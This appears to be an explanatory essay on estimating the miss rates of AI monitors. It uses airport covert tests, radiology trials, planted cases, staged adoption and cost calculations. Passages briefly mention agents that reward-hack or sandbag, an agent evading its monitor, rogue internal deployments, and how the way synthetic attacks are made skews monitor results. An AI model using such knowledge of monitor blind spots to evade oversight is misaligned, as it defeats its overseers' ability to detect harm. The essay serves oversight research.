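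However, screeners found only 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images. TIP was therefore useful for comparing screeners but overstated how many real objects they would find. Results also depended heavily on how well the testers had hidden the item. Under the researchers' statistical model, a typical screener at one of the airport's checkpoints would find a gun in about 82% of the simplest tests, 61% of the moderately difficult ones and 35% of the hardest.

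US airports did much worse in 2015. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Officials confirmed the figure, according to CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015). Recall was therefore about 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 12%. In one test, the tester set off an alarm, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

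These tests may have been harder than most real smuggling attempts. In 2013 the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees US airport screening, called such testers "super terrorists" because they knew its procedures in detail. But in *TSA* (2015), John Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the 2015 tests, told Congress that they reflected real conditions and that playing down the results would be misleading. He blamed equipment and procedures as well as human error.

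DHS OIG tested checkpoints again and reported weaknesses in the same three areas in *Covert Testing of TSA’s Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), but the government classified the detailed results. International Airport Review repeated an ABC News source's claim that screeners had failed about 80% of the tests. If so, measured recall rose from about 4% to about 20%, though the second set of tests may have been easier.

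TSA also ran its own covert tests, some by airport staff and some by headquarters teams. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared their results in *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019). At passenger checkpoints, airport staff recorded higher detection rates than headquarters teams did with the same test scenarios. GAO found that some of the airport tests were poorly concealed. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. TSA had been reporting the airport staff's higher figures to the White House budget office as a measure of performance.

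Another TSA office, Inspection, took more care to keep its tests secret. It chose airports at random, told the local director only just before testing began, and tested several checkpoints at once so that word could not spread between them. It also excluded results from officers who had already faced the same test item. But TSA was slow to fix the weaknesses that Inspection found. By September 2018, a new TSA process for resolving vulnerabilities had formally resolved none of the nine that Inspection had submitted since 2015.

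### How rarity affects human reviewers

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Doctors show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans with known cancers and 50 normal ones to a hospital's ordinary work over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an added scan. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 scans in a laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12%. The radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment,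 so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But a hospital that relied on the laboratory test would have estimated recall at 88%, when it was 70% in daily work.

The effect can be stronger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

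In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why this happens. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one, but no worse at telling targets from harmless items. The effect was larger when people received feedback after every decision, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that nothing was there. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be too high.

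Planted cases might counter this effect by making targets less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for particular letters on a screen. In one experiment, adding planted targets raised the share of ordinary targets that students found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms. In another, students looked for two letters, but the researchers planted only one. Students became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets drew students' attention to similar-looking items.

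Other attempts have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of the several remedies Wolfe's team tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases worked no better than having two people check each scan.

None of these experiments tested an AI monitor. A model that judges each event separately isn't affected by how rare harm was in earlier events, so the effect probably matters most for the people who review its flags. In the weekly example, 15 of the 515 flagged events are harmful (2.9%). If the team plants 10 harmful cases a week that reach reviewers, the share rises to 25 of 525 (4.8%), and reviewers may become more willing to call an event harmful. If so, the measured recall would apply only while the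 planting continued. The team would also have to leave planted cases out of its precision figures.

### Simulated attacks in security teams

Security teams can plant tests by simulating attacks, as Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended. The organisation allows staff or a program to carry out harmless versions of an attacker's steps on its systems, and the security team checks whether anyone notices.

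A simulated attack can test the whole path from the first log entry to the final response. Suppose a team simulates 40 attacks and follows each one:

| Stage | Attacks remaining | Share kept at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack carried out | 40 | – |
| A detection rule raises an alert | 32 | 80% |
| The AI monitor flags the alert | 28 | 88% |
| The flag survives later filters | 24 | 86% |
| An analyst acts on it | 18 | 75% |

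If the team tested only attacks that had raised an alert and stopped counting at the monitor's flag, it would report a recall of 88% (28 of 32). End-to-end recall is 45% (18 of 40). With only 40 attacks, the 95% interval runs from 31% to 60%, still far below 88%. A team that ends its test at the first flag makes the same mistake as an airport that counts an alarm as a success even when the officer then fails to find the bomb.

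The remedy is to record the outcome at every stage, which also shows where to improve. In the example, analysts dismissed a quarter of the attacks that reached them, so a better AI monitor would fix only part of the problem. The team also has to stop the test before an analyst shuts down a working server. Evans and colleagues faced a similar problem and waited until a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report before revealing that the scan was a test.

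### Planted failures in agent transcripts

A team can test a monitor that reviews AI agents by inserting misconduct into the record of a real session. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) describes doing this with coding-agent transcripts from public datasets and actual use. Apollo chooses the misconduct from a library of more than 40 types of failure. Some come from real incidents, and others are failures researchers worry could happen, such as an agent secretly pursuing its own aims.

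Apollo cannot always check with code whether an altered transcript contains the intended failure, so it uses another AI monitor to label the transcript. Apollo gives this monitor advantages an ordinary one would not have. For example, it may tell the monitor which kind of attack to expect and allow it much more computing time. Apollo still calls the resulting labels approximate.

Labelling errors can bias recall in either direction. If 5 of every 100 transcripts labelled harmful contain no real failure, a monitor that judges every transcript correctly will appear to miss 5% of the failures. But if the labelling monitor overlooks the subtlest failures, the test will contain too many obvious ones and recall will look too high. Apollo prefers tasks in which code can verify the misconduct.

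A team can also replay recorded incidents, as OpenAI did. These cases are realistic, but they include only incidents that someone discovered.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI auditors on METR's labelled agent transcripts. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in partly prompted the study. METR had relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 transcripts, and warned that these AI analysts were often unreliable and might have made errors its staff had not caught.

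Hall and Thompson repeated an earlier METR test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. The auditors looked for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Researchers had staged most of the sandbagging by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing the instructions from the record of its reasoning. A model that sandbagged without such instructions might be easier or harder to catch.

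At a false-positive rate of 5%, the monitor in the weekly example would raise about 5,000 false alarms a week instead of 500. A team that could not review that many would need a higher threshold, so it should measure recall at the threshold it uses.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are unsuitable when catching nearly every case is very important, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Even estimating becomes difficult when harm is very rare, because false alarms then far outnumber real cases.

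### The mix of easy and hard cases

Even if every planted case is realistic, the set as a whole may be easier than real events. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones. If 80% of the planted cases are easy, measured recall is:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%

But if only 30% of real harmful events are easy, actual recall is:

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 40% = 56.5%

With 20 harmful events a week, the monitor misses about 9, but the estimate from the test is about 3. Planting more cases in the same proportions would not correct this error. With 10,000 planted cases, the 95% interval for the catch rate would be about 83% to 85%, which is narrow but excludes the true rate.

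The wrong mix can also lead a team to choose the worse monitor. Suppose it compares this monitor, A, with another, B, that is worse on easy cases but better on hard ones:

| Monitor | Easy cases caught | Hard cases caught | Recall on the planted set | Recall on real events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 84% | 56.5% |
| B | 85% | 65% | 81% | 71% |

Monitor A scores higher on the test, but B would catch more real harmful events. The team can avoid this mistake by reporting easy and hard cases separately. If it doesn't know how common each kind is, it can say only that A's recall is between 40% and 95%. A single figure of 84% would hide that uncertainty. Claude Code's auto mode had miss rates from 11% to 81% in different tests, which shows how much the choice of cases can matter.

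A team can estimate the real mix of easy and hard events from the harmful events it has caught, but it has to correct for the monitor's tendency to catch the easy ones. Over ten weeks, monitor A would receive 200 harmful events, 60 easy and 140 hard, and catch about 57 of the easy ones and 56 of the hard ones. Without that correction, the team would conclude that about half of all harmful events are easy and estimate recall at 67.5%, which is still above the actual 56.5%.

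To correct this, the team divides each count by the share of such cases that the monitor caught in the planted test:

| Type | Real events caught | Share caught in the planted test | Estimated real events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 57 | 95% | 60 |
| Hard | 56 | 40% | 140 |
| Total | 113 | – | 200 |

Recall is then 113 ÷ 200, or 56.5%, which is correct. The method works only if planted cases of each type are as hard to catch as real ones of that type. It also fails for any type of attack that the monitor never catches, because there are no catches to scale up.

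### Artificial, stale and overused cases

Planted cases can be too easy because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 professional screeners 600 TIP images from an airport. In about one image in six, the weapon lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, and screeners found these weapons more easily. The researchers estimated that without such images, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. The bias was small, and the airport could reduce it by inserting weapons into images of moderately full bags instead of trays of loose items.

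A more direct check is to compare planted cases with real ones. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) describes a planned experiment for US aviation authorities that would measure screeners' hits, misses and false alarms on both real threat objects and projected images. A team that plants cases by altering agent transcripts could also use the same process to make harmless changes to some transcripts. If the monitor flags these more often than untouched transcripts, it is probably reacting to signs of editing, which would make its measured recall too high.

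Planted cases can also become less informative over time. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its TIP images each year, but hit rates still rose over the four years. The researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had begun to recognise the images. The test also became worse at distinguishing between screeners as their scores approached the maximum. A basic level of reliability required 93 images per screener in the first six months and 189 in the last six. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

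A security team can detect this problem by scoring old and new cases separately. If its monitor catches 92% of the old cases but only 78% of equally difficult new ones, the lower figure is the better guide. The new cases should also reflect current threats. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of items that represent what screeners need to find, and Apollo recommends transcript sources that are easy to refresh as agents change.

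Scores can also rise because a team has tuned its monitor to the test. If the team rewrites the instructions until the monitor catches every planted case, its score will reach 100% even if it is no better at catching anything else. People can adapt to a test in a similar way, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their TIP scores.

To prevent this, a separate group can keep some cases secret from the people who tune the monitor. These should include whole types of attack, because a monitor tuned on one example of a type may easily catch others. If it catches 93% of new cases of the types used for tuning but only 60% of the types held back, the 60% figure is a better guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar type of attack. Once the team has used the secret cases to improve the monitor, it needs new ones for the next test.

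A team cannot plant a type of attack it has not thought of, but a random audit or an outside report can reveal one. The team can then plant several variations of it to find out whether the original miss was bad luck or the monitor nearly always misses attacks of that type.

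## How can misses be made to count when a monitor is adopted?

An estimate of misses can influence the decision to adopt a monitor only if the organisation has it before deciding and has already agreed how many misses would be too many. Researchers in Sweden met both conditions in MASAI, a trial of AI in breast cancer screening. They measured both the work that AI saved and the cancers that screening missed, and they set a limit on misses before they knew the results.

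### A trial that measured savings and misses together

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) in the Swedish programme. A second reading finds more cancers, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images. In a comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

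A computer assigned 105,934 women to the two groups at random between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported the workload and the cancers found. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, added the misses:

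| | With AI | Two readings without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers (count implied by the rate) | 82 | 93 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI reduced readings by 44% and barely changed the false-alarm rate. Screening with AI also found 76 more cancers, but that alone does not prove that it missed fewer dangerous ones, because the extra cancers could have been mostly slow-growing.

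The trial's main measure was therefore the interval cancer rate. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, the cancer may have grown quickly after the screening, the radiologist may have overlooked it, or it may have been impossible to see on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in 37 cases (31%).

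The number of interval cancers therefore overstates how many cancers radiologists overlooked. It is still useful for comparing the two groups, because random assignment should make fast-growing and invisible cancers about equally common in both.

The researchers had decided that AI would be acceptable if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than two readings without it. Gommers and colleagues found 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so even the worst plausible result was just within the limit. The trial did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, but recall was significantly higher with AI.

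A 20% limit on the rise in interval cancers allowed a much larger rise in overlooked cancers. If radiologists overlook only 31% of interval cancers, as in the Swiss sample, they would have to overlook about 64% more cancers to raise total interval cancers by 20%.

Lång and colleagues also checked for a serious failure partway through the trial. After 80,000 women had enrolled, the detection rate in the AI group had to be above 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the comparison group, so the trial continued.

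*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the result is not evidence that an AI monitor can safely close security alerts without a person.

### What the trial had that AI monitors lack

The researchers could report the reduced workload in 2023 but could not report the interval cancers until 2026, since they had to wait at least two years after each woman's screening for missed cancers to appear. They could count these cancers because many eventually cause symptoms, doctors confirm the diagnosis with tissue samples, and a regional registry records it.

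A security team has no equivalent of the cancer registry where it could later look up which cleared events were harmful. The researchers also used the same version of the AI throughout the trial, but an organisation may replace its monitor several times in two years.

Random assignment is also harder for monitors than for cancer screening, because an attacker who gets past the monitor in one department can use the stolen passwords in another, whereas one woman's cancer does not affect another woman's screening.

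An organisation can still copy most of the design. It can compare the monitor with its existing process and set a limit in advance, using audit samples and planted tests in place of the registry.

### A procedure for adopting a monitor

The safest way to begin is parallel running. The monitor gives verdicts on real events, but nobody acts on them, and staff do their usual work without seeing them. People then examine every event where the monitor's verdict differed from the staff's.

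Suppose that in four weeks the staff catch 60 real attacks and the monitor flags 52, with 45 in common. The monitor missed 15 attacks that the staff caught, but found 7 others. Replacing the staff's first review with the monitor would therefore add 8 misses in four weeks, or 2 a week. The team can calculate this difference without reading the events that both cleared, because any attacks among them would be missed either way. It would need to sample those events to estimate the monitor's recall.

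Parallel running also tests the monitor on the organisation's own data. Sánchez describes a warning system that hospitals were already using for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it independently, it was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

But parallel running cannot show how people will behave once they rely on the monitor. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts missed far more malicious emails when the AI had wrongly cleared them. The organisation should therefore next use the monitor on a randomly chosen half of the work while staff handle the other half without it. It should randomise whole machines or projects, not individual alerts, because one attack can raise many alerts.

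If the team plants the same kinds of test in both halves, it can compare their end-to-end recall. The number of tests needed in each half is roughly:

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × 7.85 ÷ d²

Here p is the expected recall and d is the largest fall the organisation will accept. With the constant set at 7.85, a monitor that is just as good as the existing process has an 80% chance of passing, and one whose recall is lower by exactly d has only a 2.5% chance. If the expected recall is 75%, a team needs about 294 tests in each half to rule out a fall of 10 percentage points. To rule out a fall of three points, the margin in Bono's trial, it needs about 3,300.

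The organisation should choose d before anyone knows how much time the monitor saves. Otherwise, people who have seen a large saving may accept a larger fall in recall. The MASAI researchers also considered savings when they set their limit, but openly and in advance. They applied the limit to the upper end of the confidence interval. A team that accepted any result without a statistically significant fall could adopt a much worse monitor by running too few tests.

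The organisation can then extend the monitor's use in stages:

| Stage | What the monitor does | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Gives verdicts that nobody acts on | Upper bound on added misses is within the limit |
| Random half | Handles half of the lower-risk work | Planted tests rule out too large a fall in recall |
| Wider use | Handles 90% of the work, with a random 10% left to staff | Audits and planted tests stay within the limit |
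| After a new model, threshold or set of instructions | Returns to parallel running | Same as for the first stage |

Leaving 10% of the work to staff lets an organisation keep comparing them with the monitor and helps them stay in practice. Sánchez reports a study of doctors who looked for adenomas, growths that can become bowel cancer. Before they began using AI routinely, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations done without it. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4%. The study compared results before and after AI was introduced, so something else may have caused the fall.

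A monitor also needs new tests when the AI agents it watches change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on AISI's tests, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

### How much a miss can cost before the saving is lost

In the weekly example, raising the threshold reduced flags from 515 to 111 and added 4 misses. Suppose that a review takes 15 minutes once paperwork is included, instead of the ten assumed so far, and that a reviewer's time costs $80 an hour:

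reviews saved = 515 − 111 = 404 a week

time saved = 404 × 15 minutes = 101 hours a week

money saved = 101 × $80 = $8,080 a week

break-even cost of a miss = $8,080 ÷ 4 = $2,020

The change saves money only if a miss costs less than about $2,020 on average. That average can be high even if most misses do no damage. If one miss in 50 leads to a $500,000 breach and the rest cost nothing, the average is $10,000. The added misses would then cost an average of $40,000 a week, about five times the saving. Yet in 92% of weeks they would lead to no breach, and the team would see only the saving.

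The team could also raise the threshold only part of the way. Suppose the 200 lowest-scoring flags among the 404 include one harmful event, and the other 204 include three:

| Flags removed | Money saved a week | Added misses | Break-even cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring 200 | $4,000 | 1 | $4,000 |
| Next 204 | $4,080 | 3 | $1,360 |

If a miss costs $3,000, it is worth removing the first 200 flags but not the other 204. A team that considered only the whole change would reject it and lose the saving from the first 200.

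So far the calculation has assumed that the team knows the change adds an average of 4 misses a week. In practice it has only a count, made while the old threshold is still in use, of the real attacks that would fall below the new one. If the count averages 4 a week, the 95% upper bounds are:

| Weeks of counting | Attacks the new threshold would miss | Upper bound per week | Break-even cost of a miss |
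|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9.2 | $880 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.1 | $1,330 |
| 13 | 52 | 5.0 | $1,600 |

After four weeks, the team can raise the threshold with reasonable confidence if a miss costs less than $1,330. The same method gives a lower bound of 2.5 added misses a week, so the change probably loses money if a miss costs more than about $3,200. If the cost is between those figures, the team can keep counting misses.

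Even if the team found no added misses in one week, the upper bound would still be 3, and the break-even cost would be about $2,700. These bounds assume that harmful events occur independently, and they would be wider if one attacker caused several.

The cost of a miss is the hardest figure to obtain. An organisation can estimate it from its own past incidents, but its records probably leave out the incidents that were hardest to notice and may not include a disaster. If managers cannot agree on a figure, they can still ask whether they would accept $2,020 to let one more attack through. Unlike a chart of hours saved, this question makes the trade-off between savings and missed attacks explicit.

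### Using some of the saved hours for audits

After raising the threshold, the team can check for misses by reading a random quarter of the 404 events a week that reviewers no longer see. Each week, reading these 101 events takes about 25 of the 101 hours saved and should find about one of the four added misses.

The audit gives up a quarter of the saving and recovers a quarter of the added misses, so the break-even cost is still $2,020. But it also gives the team a continuing estimate of the added misses. If the team finds 13 misses in 13 weeks, it can estimate that the change adds 4 a week, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 7. If attackers learn to keep their activity just below the new threshold, the number it finds will rise.

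Another 25 hours would be enough to reread the 100 or so flags that reviewers now dismiss each week. The team would still have about half the saved time for other work.

The organisation needs to reserve these hours before it adopts the monitor. The full 101 hours are the work of about two and a half people, and if managers have already cut those posts, an audit will look like a new expense. The people who do the audits should not also have targets for closing alerts.

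### A scorecard that includes misses

Managers are more likely to consider misses if they see them next to the savings. The sample scorecard below covers one quarter after the threshold change. Its first two rows use the weekly example, and the other figures are invented.

| Efficiency measure | Miss estimate | 95% interval or bound | Coverage | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 303 reviews avoided a week, after the audit | 4 added misses a week, of which the audit finds about 1 | 2 to 7 a week | 90% of machines | Up to 7 days if the audit finds the miss; otherwise not measured |
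| 99.9% of events closed automatically | None found in a random 650 of the events below the old threshold | At most about 460 a week | 90% of machines | Not measured |
| Median of 9 minutes to close a flag | Reviewers dismissed 12 of 100 planted cases | 6% to 20% | 90% of machines | Not measured |
| Average of 3 hours to detect an attack | 1 missed attack reported by an outsider | Not measured | 90% of machines | 140 days for that attack |
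| 38,000 approval prompts avoided for coding agents | Not measured | Not measured | 60% of agent sessions | Not measured |

The second row needs the bound beside the zero, because a manager who saw only the zero might conclude that automatic closure was safe. In the fourth row, the average of three hours leaves out the attack that went undetected for 140 days.

Cells for anything unmeasured should be marked "not measured" instead of being left blank or filled with a zero. In this case, managers can then see that the 38,000 avoided prompts are no evidence that the coding agents are safe, and they can see which measurement to pay for next.

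### What companies should publish

Customers and regulators need similar figures from AI companies that monitor their own agents. GovAI recommends that these companies publish their coverage for each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the detection lag. It also recommends making the synthetic attacks resemble real attacks that might occur.

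Readers could multiply the first three figures to estimate end-to-end recall. If a company monitors 90% of outputs and sends 80% of synthetic attacks to reviewers, who escalate 85% of them, the estimate is about 61%. This assumes the company monitors harmful outputs as often as harmless ones. Separate coverage figures for each type of deployment would help reveal gaps like the one in OpenAI's July hacking tests.

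The fifth recommendation, that a company explain how it made its test attacks and report the results for each method, may be the hardest to meet. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful synthetic attacks, depending on how researchers had generated them. A company that followed only the first four recommendations could therefore still publish a misleading figure.

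Outside evaluators could check such figures from inside the company. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), written on behalf of Apollo Research, proposes six claims for them to test. One is that monitors run wherever the developer uses its models internally. Another is that the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, meaning an AI system running inside the company that its developers don't control.

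Another proposed claim is that the monitors can be trusted. This matters because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, which may share the faults of the agents they watch. The proposal covers whether anyone would notice an agent evading its monitor and whether the company would disclose the incident properly. It does not cover sandboxes or other ways of limiting the damage.

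Testing a specific claim gives a clearer result than a general inspection does. One unmonitored training run would disprove a claim of complete coverage, whereas "our monitoring is robust" is hard to disprove. A claim that a monitor detects rogue deployments also needs a detection rate, because it could describe a monitor that catches 60% of them or one that catches 99%.

Evaluators would need extensive access for this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), also from GovAI, recommends giving them the same access as employees who do similar work. They would examine whether monitors cover the agent activity that matters, whether they flag harmful behaviour reliably, and whether staff review the flags properly. GovAI wants the assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

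Apollo Research has begun a smaller version. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo is allowed to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to learn what it could not examine. The pilot is designed to look for models that try to subvert their developers' controls, not to measure how often monitors miss ordinary accidents. Apollo also depends on OpenAI for access, which could make it reluctant to publish a harsh result.

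Apollo itself warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings. A company could reduce that last risk by agreeing in advance which findings would make it pause or restrict its agents.

State laws add some duties for large AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. The incident-reporting rules do not require companies to publish a miss rate, and the reports would not reveal one, because a company can report only what someone has discovered. An audit could include a miss rate, but not if the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own procedures.

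### Objections to reporting misses

Once managers judge a team by its miss figure, the team has a reason to make it look good. It can plant test cases that are easy to catch, as some US airports did when they ran poorly concealed covert tests, or it can audit too carelessly to find any misses.

Miss rates can be manipulated, which is a good reason not to pay bonuses for low ones. It is a weaker reason not to measure misses, since efficiency figures can be manipulated too and are currently reported without a miss rate beside them. The organisation can have a separate group choose the tests and can hide known attacks in the audit sample to check whether auditors are reading carefully. It should also publish how many events the auditors read, because a thorough audit tends to find more misses and could otherwise look worse than a cursory one.

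Publication could also help attackers. An overall recall of 75% is of little use to them, because they cannot infer from it which attacks will succeed. They would gain much more from a list of the techniques a monitor misses, or from learning that nobody monitors a particular system. GovAI's request for coverage by type of deployment therefore carries some risk.

A company can publish totals and broad categories, and give the details to evaluators who work under its security controls. It can also release more once it has fixed a weakness. But outsiders must then trust the evaluators on the most important details.

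Auditing cleared events by random sampling alone is expensive. In the weekly example, reading 5% of them at ten minutes each would take about 21 full-time staff. Auditing the events just below the new threshold is much cheaper. It costs $2,020 a week and finds about one miss, so it pays for itself if catching a miss is worth more than $2,020. If it is worth less, the team could audit for one quarter to check its estimate and then read fewer events.

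Small organisations may not be able to afford even this. Their vendor could run planted tests for many customers and share the results by type of attack, but each customer would still need some tests on its own systems. An organisation that can't afford either option can keep a lower threshold for flagging or use the monitor only where mistakes are easy to reverse.

The objection that estimates create false confidence is harder to answer. With 20 harmful events a week, AISI's range of 0.2% to 23% implies between one miss every 25 weeks and almost 5 a week. If each miss costs $2,000, the weekly loss is between $80 and $9,200. A monitor that saves $8,080 a week before those losses would gain $8,000 a week at the low end of the range and lose $1,120 a week at the high end. A team that had used only one set of attacks would not know how uncertain its result was.

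Reporting the whole range helps, but only for attacks that people have thought to test. AISI writes that showing that synthetic attacks represent the harm that will occur in real use is an unsolved problem. It also writes, in a separate *Technical primer* (2026), that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

Without an estimate, a team still has to choose a threshold, and leaving misses out of the cost calculation amounts to assuming there are none. If the plausible range is too wide to support a decision, the organisation can limit what an undetected attack could do, for example by restricting which files an agent can read and where it can send data.
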